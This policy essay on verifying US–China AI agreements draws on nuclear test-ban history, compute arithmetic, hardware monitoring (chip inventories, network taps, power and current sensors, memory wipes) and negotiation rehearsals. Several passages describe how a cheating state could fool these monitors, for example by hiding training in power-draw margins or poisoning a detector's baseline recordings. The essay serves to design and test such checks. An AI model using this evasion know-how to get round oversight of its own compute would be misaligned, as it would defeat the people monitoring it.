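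From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, made up of government-appointed seismologists from East, West and neutral countries, worked in Geneva on a global system for exchanging data. In its first large trial, in 1984, national stations sent summary measurements, such as arrival times and wave heights, over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. A third trial, which began in 1995, sent continuous data to an experimental centre near Washington. Over the course of the trials, experience of running a network gradually replaced estimates of what one might do.

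The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 took over much of this design. Its seismic network has 50 primary stations that transmit continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that provide data on request. The total of 170 matches the network planned in Geneva in 1958, but the primary stations alone can detect smaller events than people in 1960 expected the whole planned network to detect. The treaty dropped the old idea of an annual quota on inspections. Any member can request an inspection, and it goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council approve, with no state able to veto it.

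The experts' work made a treaty easier to write but did not get governments to start negotiating. Formal negotiations began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia, France and the United States had stopped testing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

### Who decides what is adequate?

In *The politics of verification*, the political scientist Gallagher (1999) studied these debates from Eisenhower to Clinton. She found that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic argument in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies her work to AI and summarises her as arguing that technical evidence limits what people can plausibly claim, but that how much of the remaining risk to tolerate is a political decision.

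The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit fits this account best. Two administrations accepted a margin of error that a third rejected, although the seismology had not become worse. The experts of 1958 also made a political choice, perhaps unintentionally, when they settled on five kilotons.

In the earlier talks, evidence from the Hardtack II tests widened the dispute instead of narrowing it. Romney's estimates were wrong by hundreds of earthquakes a year, but officials in 1959 could not have known about the error, so it would be unfair to attribute their caution to politics alone.

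Richards and Zavales give more weight to the science. They argue that the belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a complete ban in 1963, when the leaders of all three negotiating powers apparently wanted one. Measurements also changed negotiating positions. Soviet scientists gave way on the listening posts in 1958, and the American demand for inspections fell from 20 to seven as the results from Vela came in. If seismologists had understood surface waves two years earlier, Washington might have found three inspections enough.

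But the Soviet Union withdrew even those three, and when scientists worked out the missing science in the late 1960s, it did not produce a treaty. Evidence seems to have influenced governments mainly when they already wanted an agreement, and it did much less to persuade committed opponents. John Foster, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, urged the Senate to reject the partial ban in 1963. Almost half a century later, after the National Research Council had published its findings, he and two other experts discussed their doubts about a complete ban at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2012).

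## Choosing checks for an AI agreement

An inspector of a nuclear test ban has to detect only explosions, but what an inspector of an AI agreement has to detect depends on what the states have promised. For each promise, Daley would ask what the inspector must observe, who must reveal it, whether detection would come soon enough to be useful, and what else the check would disclose. Here are rough answers for four possible measures.

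| Commitment | What someone must observe | Who could observe it | How soon | What else the check reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious AI incidents | Incidents that nobody reported | Each state, on its own networks | Within hours or days | Which systems are vulnerable |
| A human orders any nuclear launch | Who decides, inside a command post | Only the host's own forces | Before a launch | Command procedures |
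| Declaration of large training runs | Chips, where they are and what they do | Inspectors and devices in data centres | Before the run ends | Model designs, military work, spare capacity |
| Tests before a model's release | That the tested model is the released one | Evaluators with access to the model | Before release | The model's parameters and weaknesses |

Daley works through an example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and request managed access when the evidence suggested an undeclared run above the threshold. Neither country would have to stop training. Each would get a warning of the other's undeclared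 runs, but a warning is of little use if it arrives after the other side has finished the model and copied it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four tasks: confirming that the declared work took place as described, that the resulting model has the properties the rules require, that known data centres did no other work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A tool that works well for one task may be useless for the others.

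### How much computing a run takes

The computing used in a training run is

operations = chips × top speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40 per cent utilisation it does 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the United States briefly required reports from developers, then takes

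10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could use 29,000 chips for 100 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 290 days, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find it.

They have less time with newer chips or a lower threshold. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, put the top speed of Nvidia's older A100 at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The newer B200 manages about 2.25 × 10¹⁵. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips would need this long:

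| Chip | Useful operations a second | Run of 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | Run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 93 days | 930 days |
| H100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29 days | 290 days |
| B200 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 13 days | 130 days |

Inspectors who visited once a month could miss a 13-day run. The rules would also have to define what counts as an operation, because the A100 chip can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

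The same arithmetic shows how accurate a chip inventory has to be. Suppose a country has a million B200s and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The missing 20,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 64 days.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed computing threshold. If developers halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year (a hypothetical but not extreme rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. Ten thousand B200s could then train it in about a month, and with the threshold at 10²⁶, nobody would have to declare it. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more companies and more harmless work.

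AI progress may already be speeding up for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to help from AI itself. A foreign government that monitored only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the acceleration. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing, because otherwise progress in one could make up for limits on another.

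Some capability gains need no new training run. A model that writes out a hundred times as much reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much computing on each question, but the amount used to train it stays the same. Daley therefore treats the threshold as a warning sign that inspectors can feasibly monitor, and expects the parties to change what they check as the technology changes.

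### Checks that governments could use now

Baker and colleagues drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices, network taps and physical sensors. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

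Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that most methods needed years of research. But they point out that physical access can often replace immature technology. For example, an inspector can count the chips in a building and leave a security camera behind, instead of waiting for chips that can securely report their own location. How soon a check is ready therefore depends partly on politics, because a government that admits inspectors can have a workable check much sooner than one that insists on a remote device.

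| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and inspections | Where declared chips are | Usable now, given access |
| Satellite and power-supply data | Large sites, but not their workload | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Usable now, reliability unknown |
| Attestation by chips | Location or workload | Partly available, not secure against a state |
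| Network taps | Whether data traffic matches declared work | Designed but not built |
| Power and current sensors | Roughly what a chip is doing | Tested on individual chips |
| Memory wipes | That a machine has kept no hidden data | Early prototypes |

**Chip inventories.** Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a fraction *p* of the chips on a list are missing and inspectors look for *k* of them at random, the chance that they notice is

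1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, however many chips the data centre holds. But inspectors who sample from a list will never find a chip that the owner left off it. They also need production records, which are easier to compile because few factories can make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Chips smuggled before the agreement would remain a gap.

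**Satellite and power data.** Ten thousand B200 chips need roughly 20 megawatts, including servers and cooling. A site that uses this much power is easy to notice in an empty field but much harder to notice inside an industrial estate. Baker and colleagues count satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

**Interviews and whistleblowers.** A secret training run needs accomplices, any of whom might report it. If 50 people know about the run and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If the government picks loyal staff and frightens them, so that each has only a 0.2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 10 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a given country, but an open society probably leaks more than a closed one. American negotiators might therefore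 worry that whistleblowers would expose violations by their own companies but not by China.

### Checks that need new hardware

*Attestation* is a tamper-evident statement of what a chip or computer has done. The chip signs the statement with a secret key, and others can check the signature without knowing the key. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a request and times the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Anyone who extracts the key can fake the reply from somewhere else. The security features on current chips were built to keep out ordinary hackers and may not withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

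**Network taps** rely less on the AI chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator must enter the matching data into a closed facility, which checks the data against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

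The sampling formula for chips applies here too. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or 96 per cent, chance of exposing it. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device should make it hard to send the results of secret training out of the data centre over the cables, though it would not directly prevent the training itself. Guards would have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

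Schroeder de Witt (2026) shows in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm the leak can do. For instance, if two conspirators have already agreed on a plan, one needs to send the other only a yes or a no.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, proposes a system of taps and random audits that engineers could add to existing data centres. Cankaya's design targets are a cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent, and an installation time of weeks or months. No one has yet shown that a full-size system can meet these targets.

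**Memory wipes** would erase data hidden inside the machines. Inspectors send a machine a short starting number, from which it must calculate enough data to fill its entire memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations, allowing too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the new data, and so has no room for a secret model. According to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a post on experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes. Both figures are extrapolated from tests on smaller machines.

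**Power meters** appeal to inspectors because an operator can't falsify them with software. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work such a meter would miss. The energy a machine uses is

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead,

and the operator can change the energy per operation by choosing the number format, the voltage and even the numbers themselves. Suppose honest work could plausibly use anything from 100 to 120 units of energy. An operator who gets it done with 100 can spend the other 20 on secret work, and the meter reading will look normal.

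In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work on A100 chips equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This upper bound can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hides at least 0.41 of capacity. With the most extra checks, including a rerun of the declared work under observed conditions, the upper bound fell to 0.059. If these shares held for a data centre with 100,000 B200s, a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 31 days at 0.41 and about 220 days at 0.059.

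**Current sensors** did much better in a preprint published six days later, because the task was to recognise the kind of work rather than measure its amount. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the pattern of the declared work (answering queries and waiting for them) and flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it also caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with ordinary queries, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Kimpson cites earlier programs that learned from examples of training and identified it with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy, but their detection rate fell as low as 43 per cent against unfamiliar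 disguises.

The test used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the cheat didn't adapt to the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 100,000 chips would set off about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would then have to look for patterns across many chips.

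The sample recordings of honest work are another weakness. Kimpson found that mixing 18 five-second stretches of training in among 340 honest ones made the monitor miss one kind of disguised training entirely, with no alarm to warn the inspectors. A state could sabotage the monitor with 90 seconds of cheating on the day of the recording, so inspectors would need to control what runs on the chips that day.

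### When a good check defeats the deal

Even with better instruments, a check that reassures one state may frighten the other. Daley starts from an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both would welcome the limits themselves.

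Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies suffer from this more than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so a country can count them by satellite. In biotechnology, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who wants to know which has to enter a working factory full of commercial secrets. A large AI cluster is like a silo from the outside, a conspicuous building with a heavy power supply, but inside it is more like the factory, because the same chips may serve paying customers at one time and an intelligence agency at another.

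Daley adds that better monitoring can make the problem worse. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, A needs to see at least 4 to trust B's declarations and B will show at most 5. They can agree on 4 or 5. Then AI improves the analysis, and A can get the same assurance from only 3. But B realises that A can use the same analysis to extract B's secrets, perhaps years later from stored data, so B will now show at most 2 and the two can no longer agree.

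B's restrictions can then make the problem worse by leaving A less sure that B is complying. Opponents of the agreement within A use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and makes B still more afraid of spying. Even routine reports can add to that fear, since a series of them may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are.

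This loop is a prediction and need not always run in that direction. If A's requirement had fallen to 2 in the example, the deal would have survived. Harack (2026) is more hopeful in *AI Verification* and thinks new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Daley's remedy is *filterability*, which means building each check so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can verify what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but nobody has yet shown the same for a whole agreement between rival states.

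### Chips that pass through American hands

China and the United States already have a dispute of this kind over ordinary trade. American rules of January 2026 require certain advanced chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the requirement heightened Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider control or spy on a chip. By late May, Washington had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none.

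Beijing had other reasons besides its fear of backdoors. It disliked paying the US government a share of each sale and wanted to support its own chipmakers. But the fear is hard to dispel, because no test can prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. The H200 is roughly as fast as the H100, and 75,000 chips running at the H100's speed could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days, so an AI agreement would have to cover chips like these.

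The dispute suggests that attestation will be hard to agree on. If China suspects an American-designed chip of spying, it won't want that chip to report to Washington, and Washington would have little reason to believe a report from a Huawei chip. Cankaya's design therefore has each country treat as untrusted any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after an inspection. Each side would compute the hashes on its own processors and compare the results. The two sides would share only simple parts, such as a glass splitter that sends both of them a copy of every signal.

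Chinese observers at the American tests might help a little, and so might a right to pick chips at random from each shipment and take them apart. But neither would rule out a backdoor that the designers had built into every chip.

### Evidence that METR could not publish

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how sensitive disclosure is even when the host invites the inspectors in. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

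METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

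The reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same one, so readers have to rely on METR to tell the difference. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It was also willing to contradict Anthropic. After comparing the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, METR said that the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

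An American company would have more reason to withhold evidence from a Chinese inspector than from METR, because the evidence that would best convince Beijing that American AI is accelerating would also help Chinese laboratories catch up. Beijing would then get an American organisation's conclusion and a list of the missing evidence. Adding a Chinese evaluator whom both governments trusted, if one exists, would help more than a longer report.

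The investigation was also slow. It took about eleven weeks, long enough for 10,000 B200s to complete almost six runs of 10²⁵ operations. An investigation like METR's can reveal a trend, but an agreement on declared runs would also need on-site sensors or inspectors.

### How closely states have monitored each other before

Earlier treaties give some idea of how much monitoring states will accept. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. It gives a weight of 2 each to the number of checks and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to how automatically inspections begin and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means get lower weights.

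| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scored less than a third as much as START I. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explain such cases better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union, which negotiated START I, had similar arsenals and an equal interest in strict checks, whereas treaties among many states tend to have weaker checks. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the United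 States and China.

The scores are too rough to support much more. The project came out of a two-day research event, and different weights can change the ranking, so the researchers built a tool that lets users set their own. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, although it lets its main parties send observers to any station at any time. The scores also measure what a treaty provides, not whether it catches cheating. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ranks third, even though it collapsed in a dispute over Russian cheating that came long after its inspections had ended.

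*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a companion article from the same event by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification and the 2000s none. Governments evidently sign unverified agreements quite often, so a lack of ready checks need not rule out every AI measure, though it makes demanding ones much less likely.

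### From readiness to the package

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. An expert's judgment of a single check can therefore determine whether a state accepts the whole package. In the invented package with the less revealing check, state A gained 4 from notice of training runs and lost 3 from looser chip controls, for a net gain of 1. If A's experts report that the check catches very little, notice may be worth only 2. A would then lose 1 by signing and would reject the package, even though B's offer hadn't changed.

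If the experts instead call the check immature but expect a better one within two years, the negotiators could begin with chip inventories, inspections and a modest easing of the controls, then exchange larger concessions once the better check has passed an agreed test. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one suitable device, a secure processor attached to existing AI chips, in under two years. Negotiators could use an estimate like this to set the date for the second stage.

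Such verdicts can easily be wrong. A delegation that had read only the first of Kimpson's two November papers might conclude that electrical measurements can't be used to police a data centre, while one that had read only the second might think the problem was nearly solved. Amodo Design had to correct its first estimates for memory wipes because they left out part of a security requirement. Experts' interests can also distort their verdicts.

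Joint tests could correct some of these errors before governments commit to a position. Daley proposes short cycles of tests. The test ban seismologists spent two decades on theirs, which is far too long for AI. Laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists would take part, and the tests could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The participants would agree beforehand on what abilities to assume a cheat has, disclose who pays them, publish margins of error and let others repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust would handle the sensitive tests and release only the conclusions and the uncertainty. Baker and colleagues likewise call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the checks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that any American government project to build advanced AI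 should include a verification programme that works with other countries on standards.

American and Chinese engineers could start with an openly available model on rented chips in a third country. One team would hide training runs among ordinary work while the other tried to find them, and then they would swap roles. They would need many trials to establish a high detection rate. If a detector catches 188 hidden runs out of 188, as Kimpson's did, and the trials are independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 98.4 per cent of such runs. For us to be equally confident that it catches at least 99 per cent, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. The team playing the inspectors should also list everything it learned about the other team's work, because a government deciding whether to admit the detector will care about that list at least as much as about the detection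 rate.

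## Testing a proposal before offering it

A delegation can test a package by asking colleagues to play the other governments and look for reasons to refuse, much as engineers test a detector by trying to fool it. The rehearsal takes an afternoon and may prevent a real refusal, which could end the talks after the delegation has shown a rival how much it was willing to concede.

### Running a rehearsal

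*Implementing the Chairman's Guidance on Experiential Learning in PME Classrooms* (Anderson and Price, 2024) describes a rehearsal of nuclear talks for American military colleges. Three teams play the United States, Russia and China in 2030. Each team has its own instructions, an ambassador, and military, diplomatic and technical experts. The teams first meet separately, because the members of a delegation have to agree among themselves before they can bargain with the others. They then negotiate an agenda before exchanging proposals. At the end, each team writes a cable to its capital about how the others reacted.

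The agenda stage can expose a serious mismatch in what the sides expect to discuss. In this design, the American team has orders to keep missile defences out of the talks, and the other two teams have orders to bring them in. Similarly, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the American and Chinese delegations in Geneva in 2024 expected to have different conversations about AI. A colleague playing the Chinese side, told to raise chip controls at every opportunity, might have prepared the Americans for that mismatch.

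How realistic a rehearsal is depends on its instructions. In *Diplomatic negotiation*, Meerts (2014) recommends basing them on policy documents, press reports and interviews with policymakers, and choosing an issue that governments probably won't settle before the rehearsal.

A delegation with no time for role-play can test a proposal in writing. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, suggests writing a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better and seeing where the story runs into trouble. One person can do this in a day, but that person controls every character, so no character will reject the proposal for a reason the writer hasn't thought of.

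### The AI treaty exercise of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington tried out a new simulation on students from American University. The Center's policy director, who chaired the talks, describes it in *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026). Five teams, playing the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, had two and a half hours to finish a fictional treaty on AI in nuclear command and control. They started from a draft text and summaries of their national positions and red lines. The draft's core rule was that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which all five governments supported in general terms from the start.

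The teams spent most of the first session reading out formal statements. After consulting their capitals, they turned to the clauses on information and verification, where they disagreed most. The draft let each state choose from a list of ways to reassure the others. Some students liked this flexibility, while others thought it left too much room for cheating. The American team insisted on strict verification. The Chinese team wanted to tie the treaty to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. The teams also discussed whether to open the treaty to other states with nuclear weapons, including Israel and North Korea.

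The American team also faced conflicting demands at home. Its instructions said that Congress would expect robust verification, but that American industry needed protection from foreign inspection of its technology. AI negotiators are likely to face this form of Putnam's two-level game, since any check that satisfies senators may alarm the companies. Several students said they could have agreed fairly easily if the capitals had not been involved.

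A compromise proposal came late in the talks. It would have required each state to use several means of verification, with some choice over which ones. It drew interest but no consensus, and time ran out before the treaty was finished. Most of the students doubted that more time would have helped.

A compromise of this kind can still let a state avoid outside inspection. Suppose a menu has six checks, and two let outsiders examine equipment while the other four are written statements. A state that must choose any three can choose three statements. The treaty could require at least one check from each group, but then the companies and the armed forces would object to the outsiders. Even inspecting the equipment would not show who makes a launch decision. The American students had instructions to demand a kind of assurance that engineers can't yet supply.

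Real leaders have accepted a similar principle much more easily. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and context of their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because each government already favoured the restraint for its own reasons. The statement included no checks, the part the students found hardest.

The students had not expected the chair to matter much, but Erath, who chaired their negotiation, several times suggested compromises that combined points from different delegations. This is his own assessment of his contribution, though Meerts offers some support for it. In a training game for British officials, players each chaired for twenty minutes while still representing their countries. In one round, every chair passed the possible packages on like "hot potatoes", for fear of being responsible for a deal that hurt their own side, and the group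 agreed on nothing. Erath, by contrast, had no country to defend. The US-China dialogue has no neutral chair, so the two governments might do well to let someone from a third country draft compromises.

### The Vienna workshop

More experienced players took part in a three-day workshop held by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Mayhew and colleagues report that the 25 participants were diplomats, military experts and policymakers from every regional group of the United Nations, from states with and without nuclear weapons. They rehearsed a negotiation on verifying nuclear warheads. Earlier treaties mostly counted the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads, and none has verified the warheads themselves.

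The exercise used a "warhead passport", an electronic record that follows each declared warhead between the sites where its owner deploys, stores and repairs it. The system hashes the sensitive data so inspectors can confirm a warhead's identity and status without learning its design. It can only help show that an object declared as a warhead has stayed within the monitored sites, not prove that the object is a real warhead. Participants wanted the system kept off open networks and able to detect tampering.

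Hashing alone would not hide a short record. If a record contained only one of 5,000 serial numbers and one of 100 sites, a computer could hash all 500,000 combinations almost instantly and find the match. The owner therefore has to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and disclose that number only when inspectors challenge the record. States would need to take the same precaution if they exchanged hashed declarations of AI training runs.

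The participants argued over whether the opening declaration should cover every warhead or only those under treaty limits, and over who could read the passports. Participants from states without nuclear weapons objected that if only the nuclear powers did the checking, everyone else would have to take the results on trust. One group combined an opening declaration, on-site inspections and electronic tracking, with further inspections if the records didn't match.

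Most participants came to prefer starting with a simple count of warheads and adding checks on the rest of a warhead's life later. They reasoned that a limited agreement states will sign is worth more than a comprehensive one they would reject. This approach suits AI, where few of the stronger checks are ready. But the narrow first agreement must still contain something each party wants, or nobody will stay for the later stages.

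Mayhew and colleagues also collected advice from former negotiators. One recommendation is to bring out red lines early, since each party's will differ. Delegations should also distinguish three kinds of information: what they need to judge compliance, what would merely be useful, and what a state will never reveal. In the New START talks, for instance, missile telemetry was useful but not needed to judge compliance.

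The former negotiators also recommend translating technology into terms that people can bargain over. A minister can't usefully bargain over hash functions, but can decide how many records inspectors may open each month and how quickly the host must respond. The translation has to be exact. In 2009 the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, gave her Russian counterpart a button that was supposed to say "reset", but the Russian word on it meant "overload".

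### Other rehearsals

Few other groups have published results from simulated AI treaty talks. The University of Geneva's *Global Governance* (2025), a course syllabus, announced a two-day negotiation on military AI for May 2026, chaired by former ambassadors. The students were to use a Swiss method that splits a dispute into precise sub-problems that are technical enough to discuss rationally. The university doesn't seem to have published the outcome.

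Several exercises tested reactions to AI without negotiating a treaty. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, brought together 198 experts from 75 countries in 2020 and 2021 to discuss autonomy in choosing and attacking targets. In unofficial US-China talks reported by DefenseScoop (2024), the players represented invented countries. In one scenario, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon to kill a foreign pilot without anyone having ordered it. The organisers wanted to show that broad principles would not be enough for the two militaries to decide what to do next.

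*Infinite Potential*, a paper for the research organisation RAND (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of an exercise in which players advised the US president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached it and asked for government support. The players had to judge both technical claims under pressure. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity than about falling behind China were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Washington could therefore accept or reject the same package, depending on which advisers the president believes.

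Rehearsals of nuclear test inspections may be more useful for designing AI checks. Meerts describes one held in the Urals in 2003, in which 16 experts from 12 states worked through seven disputes over access. In the first, the inspectors wanted to reach the edge of a restricted military site. They appointed two legal advisers to argue about the treaty text and made no progress. In the second, they wanted to fly over an area that included a military exercise. They divided the problem into smaller ones, began with the easiest, and reached agreement.

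Another case concerned uranium mines owned by a private company. The host government was willing to let the inspectors in but first had to complete a long legal procedure, and the delay looked to the inspectors like an attempt to hide something. Inspectors at a commercial data centre could easily make the same mistake. An AI agreement should therefore set a deadline for access to private sites, and each government should change its laws beforehand so that it can meet the deadline.

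### What small exercises can show

There is some evidence that role-play predicts real decisions better than experts do. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared forecasts for eight conflicts. Students who acted out the conflicts were right in 62 per cent of 105 forecasts. Game theorists were right in 31 per cent of theirs, about the same as students who used only their judgement. But eight conflicts are a small sample. *Role Play Works* describes earlier research of this kind in which participants chose the most likely decision from a list, and a treaty has too many possible texts to list.

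Repeated runs of the same game don't always end the same way. Meerts reports that in 2008 two teams of trainee inspectors played an identical scenario and reached very similar results, despite having different leaders and ways of working. But at a conference on chemical weapons, 70 experts split into five groups to bargain over the same twenty sentences, with the same scores for each country's priorities, and the groups reached different agreements.

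A single failed rehearsal therefore reveals little about a package's chances. If *n* independent runs with similar players all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of success in such a run is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This comes to 95 per cent after one failure, 45 per cent after five and 26 per cent after ten. Even from ten failures by students, we would learn little about diplomats, who have months or years to bargain. The Middlebury Institute's *Treaty Simulation Course Builds Negotiating Skills* (2025) describes a course in which students spend a whole semester on one simulated negotiation. We also can't use the Washington exercise to estimate how often verification blocks real agreements, because its designers built that difficulty into the instructions.

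One rehearsal is enough to find a contradiction in a draft proposal, such as a promise to Congress that conflicts with a promise to industry. Girven, writing about 52 runs of RAND's AI exercises, says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction. A delegation should use its own rehearsals the same way, correcting the faults they expose without treating the outcome as a forecast.

### A review before the offer

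After a rehearsal, a delegation can go through the package once more with the following questions.

| Question | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Can each party name its gain? | The only answer is that everyone will be safer | Add something that party wants, or remove a cost |
| Does any check cross a red line? | The host accepts the rule but refuses the data | Ask only for data needed to judge compliance |
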